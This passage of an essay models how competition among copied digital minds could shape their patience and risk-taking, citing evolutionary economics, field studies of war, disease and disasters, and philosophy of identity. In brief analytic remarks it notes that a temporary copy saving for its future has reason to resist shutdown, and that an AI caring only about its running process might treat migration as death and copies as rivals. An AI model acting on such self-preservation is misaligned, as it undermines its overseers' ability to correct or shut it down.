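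Developers and customers may also decide which minds to copy, and for them patience is one trait among many. An employer choosing between a patient emulation that does 100 units of work a day and an impatient one that does 103 will copy the second, unless impatience makes it careless. Employers might even prefer workers who care little about their own future, because a temporary copy that is saving for retirement has a reason to resist being shut down. The same workers might plan decades ahead for their employer, so whether they appeared patient would depend on whose rewards were at stake.

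Hanson accepts that whoever controls reproduction changes what selection favours. If mobs punish norm-breakers, minds will evolve to please the mob, and if a government decides who may reproduce, they will evolve to win its favour. But he still expects them to do so as a means of having more descendants. He sees no way out except stopping evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and, he thinks, risk slow decay.

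The most numerous minds aren't necessarily the most influential. McCluskey imagined running a trillion copies of himself in isolation as part of an experiment. They would dominate any average over individuals but hardly affect society. A developer could also run millions of copies of an impatient but useful worker while a few very patient minds owned most of the capital. Interest rates would then reflect the owners' patience, even though almost every mind was impatient.

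## The case that competition among copies sets attitudes to risk

Competition could set a typical mind's attitude to risk in much the same way as its patience. Hanson predicted in 1997 that competition would produce patient, risk-averse minds. Whether he is right depends largely on whether a mind's copies succeed and fail separately or together.

### How a family of copies grows

Suppose the copies of a mind face the same choice in every round, where a round might be a month or a year. The safe option multiplies the number of copies that take it by 1.3. The gamble multiplies the number that take it by either 2.5 or 0.5, with equal probability.

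If there are many copies and each has its own luck, about half do well and half do badly in every round. The family then grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, the arithmetic mean of the two results. Selection favours gambling because a family that gambles outgrows one that plays safe.

If all the copies share one outcome, the whole family multiplies by 2.5 in good rounds and by 0.5 in bad ones. After t rounds, of which k were good, its size is

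N(t) = N(0) × 2.5^k × 0.5^(t−k)

In the long run about half the rounds are good, so the average growth in the logarithm of N approaches ½ ln 2.5 + ½ ln 0.5, or about 0.112 per round. This corresponds to growth by a factor of about 1.12 per round, the geometric mean of 2.5 and 0.5, so selection now favours the safe option.

The average size of a family after twenty shared gambles is still 3,325 times its starting size, the same as with independent ones. But a few extremely lucky histories account for most of that average. Only about 6% of histories reach it, and only 25% beat the safe option, which gives 190. After 100 rounds, only 3% beat the safe option. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins 2013) gives a more extreme example, in which everybody has either no children or two. A large population stays about the same size if each person's luck is independent, but if everyone shares the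 same luck, it doubles every generation until the first bad draw wipes it out.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that selection produces less aversion to independent risk than to risk that everyone shares. Selection can even favour a gamble that gives each individual worse prospects. For example, an independent even-odds gamble on 2.4 or 0.4 is worse for each copy than a shared even-odds gamble on 2.5 or 0.5, but a family that takes the independent gamble grows by a factor of 1.4 per round instead of 1.12.

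### Hanson's footnote and its correction

In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson expected evolution to favour values that are "roughly risk-neutral over the long term", meaning that each extra unit of wealth would count equally until a lineage owned nearly everything in the world. He thought this implied roughly logarithmic values for returns over short, independent periods.

The limit on world wealth reconciles the two claims. Without it, a mind that cared only about average final wealth would take the shared gamble every time, because average final wealth is the product of the average returns when periods are independent. Suppose the world contains 1,000 times a family's starting wealth. Even in the luckiest histories, the family can't have more than that, so its average wealth after twenty shared gambles is about 169 times the start instead of 3,325. The safe option gives 190 times the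 start after twenty rounds, and after 27 it gives the family all the world's wealth, so no gamble can do better.

A mind with logarithmic utility reaches the same answer by judging each round separately, because it values the shared gamble the same as a certain 1.12. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with any other attitude to risk will almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility.

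The footnote required periods to be independent of one another but did not cover whether copies were. Hanson addressed this in April 1997. After writing that sexual reproduction should produce only slight risk aversion, he added, citing Robson, that a large population should have very little aversion to independent risks but strong, logarithmic aversion to shared ones. He suggested this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague.

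Even people strongly averse to shared risk should accept some of it. When another member of the list described risk-averse people as buyers of government bonds, Hanson replied that the right investment depends on its price. In the example, a family should take the shared gamble if the safe option multiplies the family by only 1.1.

People seem to dislike shared risk a little more than independent risk. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes an experiment by Oprea and Robalino in which each participant chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. A laser then fired at a random height, and the participant earned money for each box only if the laser missed the stack. A risk-neutral person would stack 25. Participants stacked 19.5 on average when playing alone, and fewer when the same laser also threatened 30 other people's stacks. They stacked fewer even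 when their choice had no effect on the others' earnings, which suggests that they were not just being careful with other people's money. The extra caution disappeared if the others tended to win when the participant lost.

In the version where participants chose for the whole group, the change was modest, about as large as the usual difference between men and women. The participants were also in small groups playing for money, whereas the theory concerns whole populations and numbers of offspring. An emulation that kept human preferences might therefore start with only a mild dislike of shared risk, which selection could still change a great deal.

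### Which risks copies would share

One person's risk of a heart attack is mostly independent of another's because their bodies differ. If an emulation's simulated brain had a comparable defect, every copy would have it too. In 1994, Hanson considered the possibility that uploads might "go crazy in some now unknown way" after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Copies with similar amounts of experience would reach that point at about the same time.

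Copies also share risk because they have the same skills. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one upload. If the law changed or somebody wrote a program that did the job better, they would all lose their work at once, whereas a human lawyer's relatives mostly have other jobs. He also suggested that lenders might lend to a copy family as a whole, in which case the copies would share their debts.

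| Source of loss | Among people | Among copies of one mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or a broken machine | Mostly independent | Independent if they run in different places |
| Hidden mental or physical defect | Mostly independent | Shared |
| A skill losing its value | Shared within a trade | Shared by every copy with that skill |
| A bad investment | Partly shared | Shared if all the copies reason alike from the same information |
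| A flaw in the software that runs the mind | No close equivalent | Shared, possibly with unrelated minds |

Copies might reduce some of these risks if, as Hanson expected, they tried to be different from one another. He pointed out that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart. Different interests might stop the copies from all making the same investment, but the copies would still share any flaw in their software.

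Partial sharing is probably more realistic than either extreme. Suppose that in each round a fraction s of the gambling copies all get the same outcome and the rest get independent outcomes. The family multiplies by 1.5 + s in good rounds and by 1.5 − s in bad ones, so its long-run growth is √(2.25 − s²) per round.

| Choice | Growth per round | Typical size after 20 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
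| Gamble, no common outcome | 1.50 | 3,325 |
| Gamble, 25% share an outcome | 1.48 | 2,509 |
| Gamble, 50% share an outcome | 1.41 | 1,024 |
| Gamble, 75% share an outcome | 1.30 | 187 |
| Gamble, all share an outcome | 1.12 | 9 |
| Safe option | 1.30 | 190 |

The gamble remains better until about three-quarters of the copies win or lose together. Selection can therefore favor risk-taking even when many copies share the same outcome, at least when a bad round only halves their number.

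A shared chance of losing everything is much worse. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of multiplying a family by 10 and a 1% chance of destroying it. A family that commits every copy will last about 100 rounds on average. If it keeps 1% of its copies out of each gamble, it can rebuild after a disaster, and it still grows by a factor of about 9.2 per round.

### Gradual changes and sudden losses

Robson's model divides time into generations, and its result changes if reproduction is continuous. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, distinguish changes in birth and death rates from disasters that remove part of a population at once. Selection produces the same attitude to shared and independent risks when the risks affect these rates, but less tolerance of shared risks than of independent ones when the risks are disasters.

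Suppose a family of emulations can copy itself at 10% a month when demand for its work is high and 2% when demand is low, and that each condition holds half the time. If all the copies have good and bad months together, the family grows by about 6% a month in the long run. It would also grow by about 6% if demand varied independently for each copy, provided that demand for a new copy did not depend on demand for its original.

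If each month brings a 1% chance of a cyberattack that erases 99% of a family of copies within an hour, the family's long-run growth rate falls by 4.6 percentage points a month. If each copy separately faced a 1% chance of being erased, the rate would fall by about 1 point. Selection should therefore make copies much more worried about shared software flaws than about slow months.

*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that the two models are consistent. Multiplying by 2.5 or 0.5 in a round is the same as growing continuously at 92% or −69%. Those rates average 11%, which again gives a multiple of 1.12 per round. The models differ in the safe alternative they use, since Robson compares the gamble with the average multiple, while Robatto and Szentes compare it with the average rate.

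Robson and Samuelson also find that, once age is taken into account, shared and independent risks affect growth differently even in continuous time. If fertility starts only after a delay, as it does in humans, shared swings in birth rates can again slow growth. A copied mind has no childhood and may be ready for copying at once, which would weaken this reason for caution, though a long training period might restore it.

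Shared disasters can also make evolved minds less patient. Robson and Robalino explain that when a disaster strikes all ages equally, the evolved discount rate is the growth rate that would occur without any deaths. Suppose a family of copies grows by 10% a year between disasters, and each year has a 2% chance of a disaster that kills 99% of the copies. The evolved rate is then almost 10%. The rule that adds mortality to population growth predicts only about 2%, because long-run growth is close to zero and each copy's risk of death is about 2% a year. Robson and Robalino calculate that such disasters could have given humans a rate of about 5.5%. Genetic evidence suggests that one cut the number of human ancestors from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago.

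### When copies inherit their original's luck

In the cases so far, each copy's luck has been either independent or shared by the whole family. A copy can also begin with the results of a gamble that its original won, such as a valuable skill. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) studies this case in an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually in continuous time. Each individual draws a birth rate at random and passes it on to its offspring. Parent and offspring each keep that rate until they make a new draw of their own.

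Suppose each individual draws a birth rate, with a 10% chance of 5% a year and a 90% chance of zero, and nobody dies. The average draw is 0.5%, which is also the population's growth rate if offspring don't inherit their parents' results. If they do, and individuals draw again about once a century, the population grows at 4.1% a year, because those who drew 5% and their offspring soon make up most of it. If they draw again every ten years, growth is only 0.9%. A guaranteed birth rate of 1% a year would therefore produce slower growth than the gamble when individuals redraw once a century, but faster growth when they redraw every ten years.

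Heller and Robson prove that growth exceeds the best possible birth rate minus the rate of new draws, however unlikely the best result is. They also assume that each extra unit of resources adds fewer offspring than the last, which makes most gambles over resources unattractive. Together, these imply that competition favours minds that are cautious about ordinary gambles but like a small chance of a very large gain. This supports Hanson's expectation that uploads would come to accept ventures that usually fail but occasionally pay very well.

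The benefit depends on having many independent draws. Heller and Robson also let whole families ("dynasties") draw new birth rates together. In an infinite population this makes no difference, and the total can grow forever even though every family eventually dies out. They then simulated a finite population of 3,000 individuals in 300 families, with a birth rate of either 0% or 2% and a death rate of 1.4%. The predicted growth rate was 0.014% a year with many independent families, and -0.4% if everyone shared the same draws.

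When individuals rarely moved between families, a couple of families came to hold most of the population. The whole population's growth then depended on the luck of those families, and it died out. When individuals changed family as often as families' luck changed, no family held more than about 2% of the population, and growth was close to the prediction for an infinite population.

Copies of one mind can't easily join another family, but they could learn its trade or move to its software, which might also spread the risk. If most emulations are copies of a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, the largest families may already be big enough for the risks their members inherit to become risks they all share. Selection could then favor bold families for a long time but eliminate them after they had become dominant.

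### Why a mixed population can do better

If everyone must have the same attitude to a shared gamble, the best attitude is logarithmic. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) shows that a mixture of attitudes can do better. In its model, reproduction is asexual, and everyone in a generation chooses between the same safe option and shared gamble, which can change from one generation to the next.

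Mixing helps because some members of the family are protected whichever way the gamble turns out. If a fraction a of the family takes the earlier gamble on 2.5 or 0.5 and the rest take the safe 1.3, the family multiplies by 1.3 + 1.2a in good rounds and by 1.3 − 0.8a in bad ones. The geometric mean is highest when a is about 27%, where the family grows by a factor of 1.327 per round, compared with 1.3 if everyone plays safe and 1.12 if everyone gambles. After 100 rounds, the mixed family is almost eight times as large as one that always played safe.

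If people differ in risk aversion, they can produce roughly this mixture without anyone calculating it. On the textbook account, relative risk aversion equals η in the Ramsey formula. It is 0 for a person who cares only about the average payoff and 1 for a person with logarithmic utility. The gamble is worth as much as a certain payoff of 1.5 to a person with risk aversion of 0, 1.12 to a person with risk aversion of 1, and 0.83 to a person with risk aversion of 2. If relative risk aversion is spread evenly between 0 and 2, everyone below about 0.52 takes the gamble over the safe 1.3. That is 26% of the population, very close to the ideal share.

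Heller and Nehama tested different populations on 10.7 million randomly generated choices. The table shows how much of the best possible growth each population lost per generation.

| Population | Growth lost |
|---|---|
| Everyone always plays safe | 29.8% |
| Everyone is neutral about risk | 7.7% |
| Everyone has relative risk aversion of 2 | 7.6% |
| Everyone has logarithmic utility | 2.1% |
| Relative risk aversion spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

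Heller and Nehama also cite life insurance data suggesting that about 80% of people fall between 0 and 2. This fits their model, but people could differ for many other reasons, and the insurance decisions concern money rather than numbers of offspring. The model also allows only one risky option per generation. If several independent gambles were equally good, dividing the gamblers evenly among them would be better.

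Mixing has no benefit when each copy's luck is already independent, because the risk is already hedged. Ruixun Zhang, who worked on a related model, made this point to MIT Sloan.

### Whether identical copies could form the mixture

Heller and Nehama's mixture doesn't require genetic differences. A single set of genes can produce different levels of risk aversion in different individuals, or each individual can draw a level at random for every decision. But identical copies running deterministic software will all make the same choice if they receive the same information, and the family will then grow by 1.3 instead of 1.327.

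Random numbers could fix this if each copy starts with a different random seed, the number from which a program generates the rest. In a family of 1,000 where each copy has a 27% chance of gambling, usually between 240 and 300 will gamble. In a family of three, there is a 41% chance that all the copies make the same choice. Small families would do better to assign the roles, for example by numbering the copies. Hanson suggested that some families might centralise decisions about how many copies to make, and they could decide which copies gamble in the same way.

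Copies could also reach the right mixture if each tried to maximise its expected share of the family. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Philip Curry in which selection favours individuals who maximise their own offspring relative to everyone else's. When 27% of the family gambles, its average growth is 1.625 in good rounds and 1.083 in bad ones. A gambler's expected growth relative to the family average is then ½ × (2.5 ÷ 1.625) + ½ × (0.5 ÷ 1.083), which is 1. The safe option also gives 1, so no copy has a reason to switch. Gambling would be the better choice if fewer copies gambled, and the worse one if more did.

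Heller and Nehama doubt that human ancestors could have used this method, because they would have needed to know what everyone else was choosing. A family of digital minds might have that information in a shared database. The copies would have to choose one after another or adjust their choices as the totals changed, because identical copies that checked the database at the same moment would all switch together.

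Each copy must also accept its role. In a bad round, the gamblers lose half their number while the others grow by 30%. A copy that cared only about its own descendants, and valued their number logarithmically, would refuse the gamble. It might accept if the copies pooled their gains or if it cared about the whole family. An owner who controlled all the copies could also divide them between the two options without changing their attitudes to risk.

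## Do people's patience and risk-taking follow their chance of dying?

No human has had an open-ended life, but many people have seen their chance of dying change or learned something new about it. If open-ended life would make a digital mind patient and careful, people who come to expect longer lives should become somewhat more patient and careful, and people in danger should become less so. If impatience and fear are mostly built into the brain, as in the case for inherited preferences, these changes should be small.

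### When people expect longer or shorter lives

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and kills over the next fifteen to twenty years. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people with the same initial risk who did and did not turn out to carry it. Carriers completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with roughly 10% less college attendance. An earlier version of the paper had a main estimate of 0.40. The same reasoning predicts that carriers will smoke more and go to fewer cancer screenings, because they have less future health to protect.

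People inherit the mutation by chance, so this comparison is unusually clean. Its main weakness is that the disease can affect concentration and mood years before diagnosis, so some carriers may have left college because they were already slightly ill.

Better medical care in Sri Lanka cut deaths in childbirth from 1.8 to 0.5 per hundred births between 1946 and 1953, as the government expanded clinics, trained more midwives and provided free ambulances. Women had about five children each, so their lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was around 9% before the decline. The risk fell much further in some of the country's nineteen districts than in others. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, used this variation to study how girls' education changed relative to boys' in each district.

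The decline added 1.5 years, or 4.1%, to the time a fifteen-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. It raised girls' schooling by 0.17 years (4.0%) and their literacy by one percentage point (2.5%). The elasticities are therefore between 0.6 and 1.0, close to the Huntington's result.

The study has no data on what families believed about their daughters' chances of survival. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney assume that people noticed the change, which seems reasonable for a danger this large and this easy to recognise. The estimate would also be wrong if something else had helped girls more than boys in the same districts. Fewer girls lost their mothers, for example, but the fall in the number of orphans was much too small to explain the result. In the study's model, parents decide how long a child stays at school, so the result may reflect how people plan for their children more than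 how they plan for themselves.

In the same model, a lower risk of death keeps daughters at school longer because their education pays off for more years. The family's discount rate never changes, so more schooling doesn't show that anybody became more patient. Suppose a course costs £20,000 and raises earnings by £1,500 a year for the rest of a person's life. The table shows what those extra earnings are worth today, using discount rates that leave out the chance of dying.

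| Discount rate | 20 years left | 40 years left | Endless life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | £4,539 | £4,545 | £4,545 |
| 5% | £18,964 | £25,940 | £30,000 |
| 2% | £24,726 | £41,300 | £75,000 |

At a discount rate of 5%, the course is worth buying for someone with forty years left to live but not for someone with twenty, though both are equally patient. At 33%, the average rate in experiments, the twenty extra years add only £6 to the course's value. If families discounted that steeply when they chose an education, a longer life would hardly have affected their choices. The responses in Sri Lanka and among people with the Huntington's mutation therefore suggest that people discount future earnings much less than volunteers in experiments discount payments.

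A longer life might also make people more patient. The economists Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan proposed in 1997 that people can teach themselves, with some effort, to care more about the future, and that they will make more effort when they expect the future to bring them more. Neither study can test this idea because neither measured patience separately from education.

There is less evidence about caution. Earlier work by Emily Oster, cited by Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, found that people did more to avoid HIV in places where they were less likely to die of something else, such as malaria or childbirth. This fits the idea that people protect their lives more when they have more years to lose. But places with less malaria may also differ in other ways, for instance in income or access to doctors.

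### Living through a war

*Violent conflict and behavior* (Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments run in 2009 with 300 household heads in 35 rural communities in Burundi. Armed groups had attacked 24 of them during the civil war. To measure risk-taking, the researchers offered a choice between a sure sum and a 30% chance of 2,000 francs, which was more than a day and a half's wages. To measure patience, they offered a choice between 1,000 francs the next day and a larger sum two weeks later.

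People from the worst-hit communities took more risks and were less patient. Where the war had killed 5% of the inhabitants, risk-taking was an estimated 0.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra payment people wanted for waiting two weeks, which averaged 40%, was about 6 percentage points higher. In real life, they also grew more cash crops, which are riskier but more profitable, and spent less on improving their farms. However, exposure to the war made no clear difference to risk-taking when the gamble was over losses instead of gains.

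The result for patience is the weaker of the two. It is statistically significant only when the researchers control for differences between households and communities. Their largest estimate falls by about four-fifths and is no longer significant when they include only households whose head was of the same sex in 1998 and 2009. Nobody had run these games before the war, so the communities might already have differed, although Voors and colleagues present evidence that the attacks were largely indiscriminate.

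Fear of dying can't explain the impatience. The area had seen no war-related violence for several years and the delay was only two weeks, so Voors and colleagues think it unlikely that people took the earlier payment for fear of being killed before the later one. Even the wartime risk of death would have been far too small to explain the effect. In the worst-hit community, the war killed 15.6% of the inhabitants over eleven years, which is about 1.5% a year, or 0.06% every two weeks. The estimates imply that exposure to this much violence raised the two-week discount rate by about 18.5 percentage points, roughly three hundred times the two-week risk of death. Victims were also no more pessimistic than others about their future security.

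*Violence and Risk Preference* (Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues, 2014) found no direct link between violence and risk-taking in Afghanistan. Among 816 people, those from neighbourhoods where military records showed at least one successful attack since 2002 made much the same choices as everyone else. The choices were hypothetical, because it was too dangerous for interviewers to carry large sums of money, and nearly half the people they approached declined to take part.

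Violence did affect people's choices when they had just recalled something frightening. Before the choices, interviewers asked a random third of participants to describe something that had frightened them in the past year. In neighbourhoods that had suffered an attack, this made people more willing to gamble when both options were uncertain, but had a much smaller effect when one option was a sure payment. Callen and his colleagues concluded that fearful memories increase the extra value people place on certainty. They measured this value in percentage points of the chance of winning 450 afghanis, about three days' wages. It averaged 37 points, and was 6 points higher among people who had both lived near an attack and recalled something frightening.

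This pattern did not appear in neighbourhoods where attacks had failed, for example because somebody found the bomb in time. A failed attack is also a sign of danger, so people seem to have been reacting to what they had lived through rather than to an estimate of their chance of dying.

The finding about certainty may come from how the questions were set up. On one list, participants showed how high the chance of 450 afghanis had to be before they would give up a sure 150. On a similar list, they did the same for giving up an even chance of 150 or 450. Callen and colleagues report that 63% of participants switched at the same row in both lists. Someone who switched at 62% both times, perhaps without much thought, would appear to value certainty at 38 percentage points, almost exactly the average. Vieider (2018), in a comment also titled *Violence and Risk Preference*, designed new lists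 to separate a liking for certainty from random choice, and the results fit random choice better.

Young Kenyans became more cautious about risk after the violence that followed the disputed election of December 2007. The fighting interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people, and *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2019) compares answers from before and after the crisis. The share of people who were neutral about risk or liked it fell by about a quarter. These lotteries were also hypothetical, but people's answers did predict who migrated and who started a business. The crisis disrupted trade and travel as well, so the danger of being killed was not the only thing that had changed.

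### Disasters

Natural disasters seem to make people more cautious with money more often than they make them bolder. Kiely and Sugastti (2026), in *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences, Subjective Expectations*, followed Vietnamese households before and after Typhoon Ketsana in 2009. A year later, people in the storm's path were more risk averse than those who had escaped it, and the effect lasted up to four years. *Shaking Things Up* (2020) relies on an accident of timing like the one in Kenya. Two large earthquakes hit the area around Tirana, Albania, while researchers were running experiments there on migration. People affected by the earthquakes became both more risk averse and less patient.

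Some of these events threaten incomes much more than lives. *Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences* (Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak, 2025) matched rainfall records to repeated surveys of the same Indonesians. Each extra year of low rainfall made people more likely to be risk averse and impatient. The chance of dying probably explains little of this effect, because a dry year can ruin farmers financially but seldom kills them. The largest comparison, *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues, 2024), used data from 64 countries. People who had recently been through a disaster were on average more risk averse and less patient, especially if they had few resources to help them recover.

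In contrast, Callen and colleagues say one study found that Hurricane Katrina had made people more willing to take risks, an effect that seemed to fade within a year. Baumann (2016), apparently a student paper, collected 58 studies of how various shocks affect risk-taking. About half found that people took fewer risks afterwards, a quarter found that they took more, and the rest found no effect or mixed effects. The studies' methods differ so much that an average of their effect sizes would be hard to interpret.

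Lost wealth could explain much of the added caution. A person with logarithmic utility and savings of £10,000 would pay about £12.50 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses £500. If a flood reduced the savings to £1,000, the same person would pay about £134. An experimenter would record a sharp rise in risk aversion, although the person's utility function hadn't changed.

The Ramsey formula gives a similar explanation for the impatience. Suppose a drought cuts a family's consumption by 20% and the family expects to recover within a year. It then expects its consumption to grow by about 22%. With η at 1, the wealth effect alone adds 22 percentage points to its discount rate for that year, because the family would value money more while it is poor. Shocks that don't make people poorer, or that bring in generous aid, needn't have this effect.

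Emotions might explain some of the disagreement. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues surveyed 973 Americans, asking some to write about what made them afraid and others about what made them angry. Fear made people judge risks more pessimistically, and anger made them more optimistic. So a war that leaves people angry could make them bolder, while an earthquake that leaves them afraid could make them more cautious. The studies also took place at different times after the event, from a few weeks or months in some cases to several years in Burundi, by which time cautious people may have moved away.

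Almost all of these studies measure people's willingness to risk money, but the argument about having more years to lose is about risks to life. So neither the caution in Kenya nor the boldness in Burundi is good evidence for or against that argument.

### Comparisons between countries and ages

The Global Preferences Survey, which Armin Falk and his colleagues published in 2018, covers 80,000 people in 76 countries. By its measure, people tend to be more patient in richer countries, where they also live longer. In 2017, Adam Bulley and Gillian Pepper used an older survey from 46 countries to look for a separate effect of life expectancy. Fewer people were willing to wait for a larger payment in countries with lower life expectancy, even after Bulley and Pepper adjusted for income per head and region.

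The differences in adult mortality are probably too small to produce this directly. If a thirty-year-old's yearly risk of death is 0.5% in one country and 0.1% in another, that difference accounts for a gap of only 0.4 percentage points between the two countries' discount rates at that age. People in the more dangerous country may also have more reason to doubt that a promised payment will arrive, or may need the money sooner.

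Comparisons between ages fit the theory less well. A seventy-year-old is much more likely to die this year than a thirty-year-old and has fewer years to lose, so under the theory old people should be less patient and readier to risk their lives. But in 2016 Rui Mata and his colleagues found, in data on about 147,000 people from 77 countries, that people's self-reported liking for adventure and risk fell with age almost everywhere, though less in countries with more hardship. Falk and his colleagues found that patience was highest in middle age. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of mortality, because ageing also brings frailty and older people grew up in different times, but they suggest that other influences easily outweigh any effect it has.

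In 2017, Pepper and Daniel Nettle set out a more specific theory of why poorer people tend to discount the future more and take less care of their health. They argue that this behavior depends on the risk of death that people can't control. Someone who expects to die young from pollution or violence gains less by giving up smoking. In earlier experiments, they led some participants to believe that uncontrollable dangers cause many deaths, and these participants became more likely to choose chocolate over fruit as a reward. Dangers that participants thought they could control did not have this effect.

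Choosing a snack is very different from a lifetime of saving or smoking, and most of the evidence outside the laboratory is correlational. Poverty can make people take money early without any thought of death, as in the drought example. Jean-Baptiste André and François Rousset questioned a related evolutionary argument in 2020. A danger that kills people at the same rate at every age raises mortality and slows population growth by the same amount. The formula for the discount rate adds mortality to population growth, so the two changes cancel and selection favours the same rate as before. This doesn't refute Pepper and Nettle, because people might still learn to respond to danger during their own lives, but it removes one reason to expect that such a response evolved.

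### Reminders of death

Nicholas Kelley and Brandon Schmeichel asked 118 people in 2015 to think about either their own death or dental pain, then offered them $50 immediately or more in three months. Those who had thought about death would wait for $66.67, while the others wanted $72.84. If the reminder of death had the same effect as a higher chance of dying, it should have made people less patient. Kelley and Schmeichel suggested that thinking about death leads people to think more abstractly, which makes the future seem more important.

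The result comes from one small experiment, and related findings have not replicated well. In 2011 Vladas Griskevicius and his colleagues reported that reading about danger made people who had grown up poor more impatient and more willing to gamble, and had the opposite effect on people who had grown up richer. Pepper and her colleagues failed to reproduce this in three attempts with British participants. In Many Labs 4, seventeen laboratories with 1,550 participants failed to reproduce a classic finding that reminders of death make people defend their country more strongly against criticism. That experiment used the same kind of reminder, though it did not measure patience.

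Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret, because the participants already knew they would die and learned nothing new about when. Much weaker prompts can also change measured patience. Growiec and Prettner cite a study in which people were more patient in natural landscapes than in urban ones, though the surroundings presumably didn't affect their life expectancy.

### What carries over to minds that do not age

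The results on education carry over best to digital minds, because they depend only on the chooser counting the years in which an investment will pay off. A digital mind that knows its owner will delete it in five years is in a similar position to someone with the Huntington's mutation. It should turn down a long training course even if it is very patient, but might accept the course if its owner extended its contract to fifty years.

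The size of the effect doesn't transfer so easily. In the table above, doubling a person's remaining life from twenty to forty years makes the course worth 37% more at a discount rate of 5%, and going from forty years to an endless life adds only 16%. At 2%, the increases are 67% and 82%. We can't tell which of these cases applies from an elasticity of 1.0 among people who gain or lose a few years or decades. Extending that elasticity to an endless life would also imply unlimited schooling.

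Effects that depend on trauma might occur in some copies of a mind but not others. An emulation that survives an attack on its data centre would probably remember it much as a person would. A copy restored from the previous night's backup would only hear about the attack, so it would be more like the Afghans who lived near failed attacks. Poverty would affect both copies. If wages stay close to the cost of hosting, as Hanson expects, a single bad month could make an emulation as cautious and impatient as an Indonesian farmer after a dry year, however long it might live.

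None of these studies includes anyone who no longer expected to die. The closest case may be a young adult from a family with Huntington's disease who tests negative and can then expect to live several decades longer. That is a large change for a human, but the person still expects to grow old and die, and has no backup copy.

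## What each theory of survival implies for choices about copies, resets and delay

Human evidence can't show how a mind with a backup ought to choose, because that depends partly on whether the mind restarted from it is the same one. Philosophers have disagreed about similar cases for decades. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% leaned towards a psychological theory of identity, which says a person survives as long as memories and other mental states carry on in the right way. Another 17% leaned towards a biological theory, which requires the brain or organism to survive. The two groups differed sharply over a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. Supporters of psychological theories called this survival rather than death by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological theories called it death by 70% to 12%.

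### Four views of what a mind should care about

A mind could care only about the process that is running now. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) points out that an AI that thought this way might treat a move to another server as death and every copy of itself as a rival.

Or it could care about any psychological continuer, meaning a later mind whose memories and character derive from its own. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a surgeon dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a different body. The original person can't be identical to both resulting people, since they are not identical to each other. Parfit thought this didn't matter, because the original person is related to each of them in the way that makes ordinary survival worth caring about.

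Parfit also thought that this relation is partly a matter of degree. Continuity is an unbroken chain of overlapping memories and intentions, while connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a particular day. An eighty-year-old is continuous with the ten-year-old she was but may have few direct links to her. A mind that cares about connectedness gives more weight to later minds that have more direct links to it.

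Finally, a mind could care about its whole family of copies, including those running beside it.

| What the mind cares about | Erasure just after copying | A reset every night | Paying for a backup | Saving for a distant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This running process | Death | Death every night | Worthless to the mind itself | Only if this process will still be running |
| Any psychological continuer | No loss | A lost day, if the restored mind counts as a continuer | Worth paying for, on the same condition | Worthwhile, however much the mind will have changed |
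| Connectedness | Almost no loss | A small loss | Worth more if the backup is recent | Worth less as connectedness fades |
| The whole family | Loses one member's contribution | Loses whatever the family could have learned | Worth it if it protects the family | Worthwhile even if another copy collects |

Chalmers also describes closest-continuer theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. If a machine scans Dave's brain without harming him, the digital version is somebody else, but if the scan destroys the brain, the digital version is Dave. A mind that believed this would value a backup, and could even count on surviving as a copy already running elsewhere. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on what happens to someone else.

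### Fading connectedness as a discount rate

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that people may rationally care less about their distant future if they will have few direct links to the person who lives it. Delay by itself makes no difference. A mind that spends a century paused and resumes unchanged should care about a reward at the end as much as if it came tomorrow. If a mind loses a fixed share κ of its links each year, κ joins the other parts of the discount rate:

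r = δ + h + κ + ηg

With κ at 2%, a reward due in 35 years counts for about half as much as an immediate one, before any other discounting. Psychologists have looked for this effect by comparing people who feel more connected to their future selves with people who feel less connected.

The rate need not be constant. Suppose half of a mind's links are permanent and it loses 40% of the others each year. Its connectedness is 80% after one year, 50.3% after ten and 50.2% after eleven. Like the hyperbolic chooser described earlier, it would take £100 now over £120 next year but plan to wait if the same choice were ten years away. When that time comes, it has newer memories that fade just as quickly, so it takes the £100. Unlike a mind that doesn't know its hazard rate, it would not become more patient on finding that it had survived.

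A case Bernard Williams described in 1970 counts against discounting by connectedness. Somebody threatens to torture you tomorrow and adds that you will have lost all your memories by then. Most people would still be afraid, and the prospect of amnesia might make the fear worse. If that fear is reasonable, a mind has more at stake in its future than its surviving memories and aims suggest.

### Eigenism

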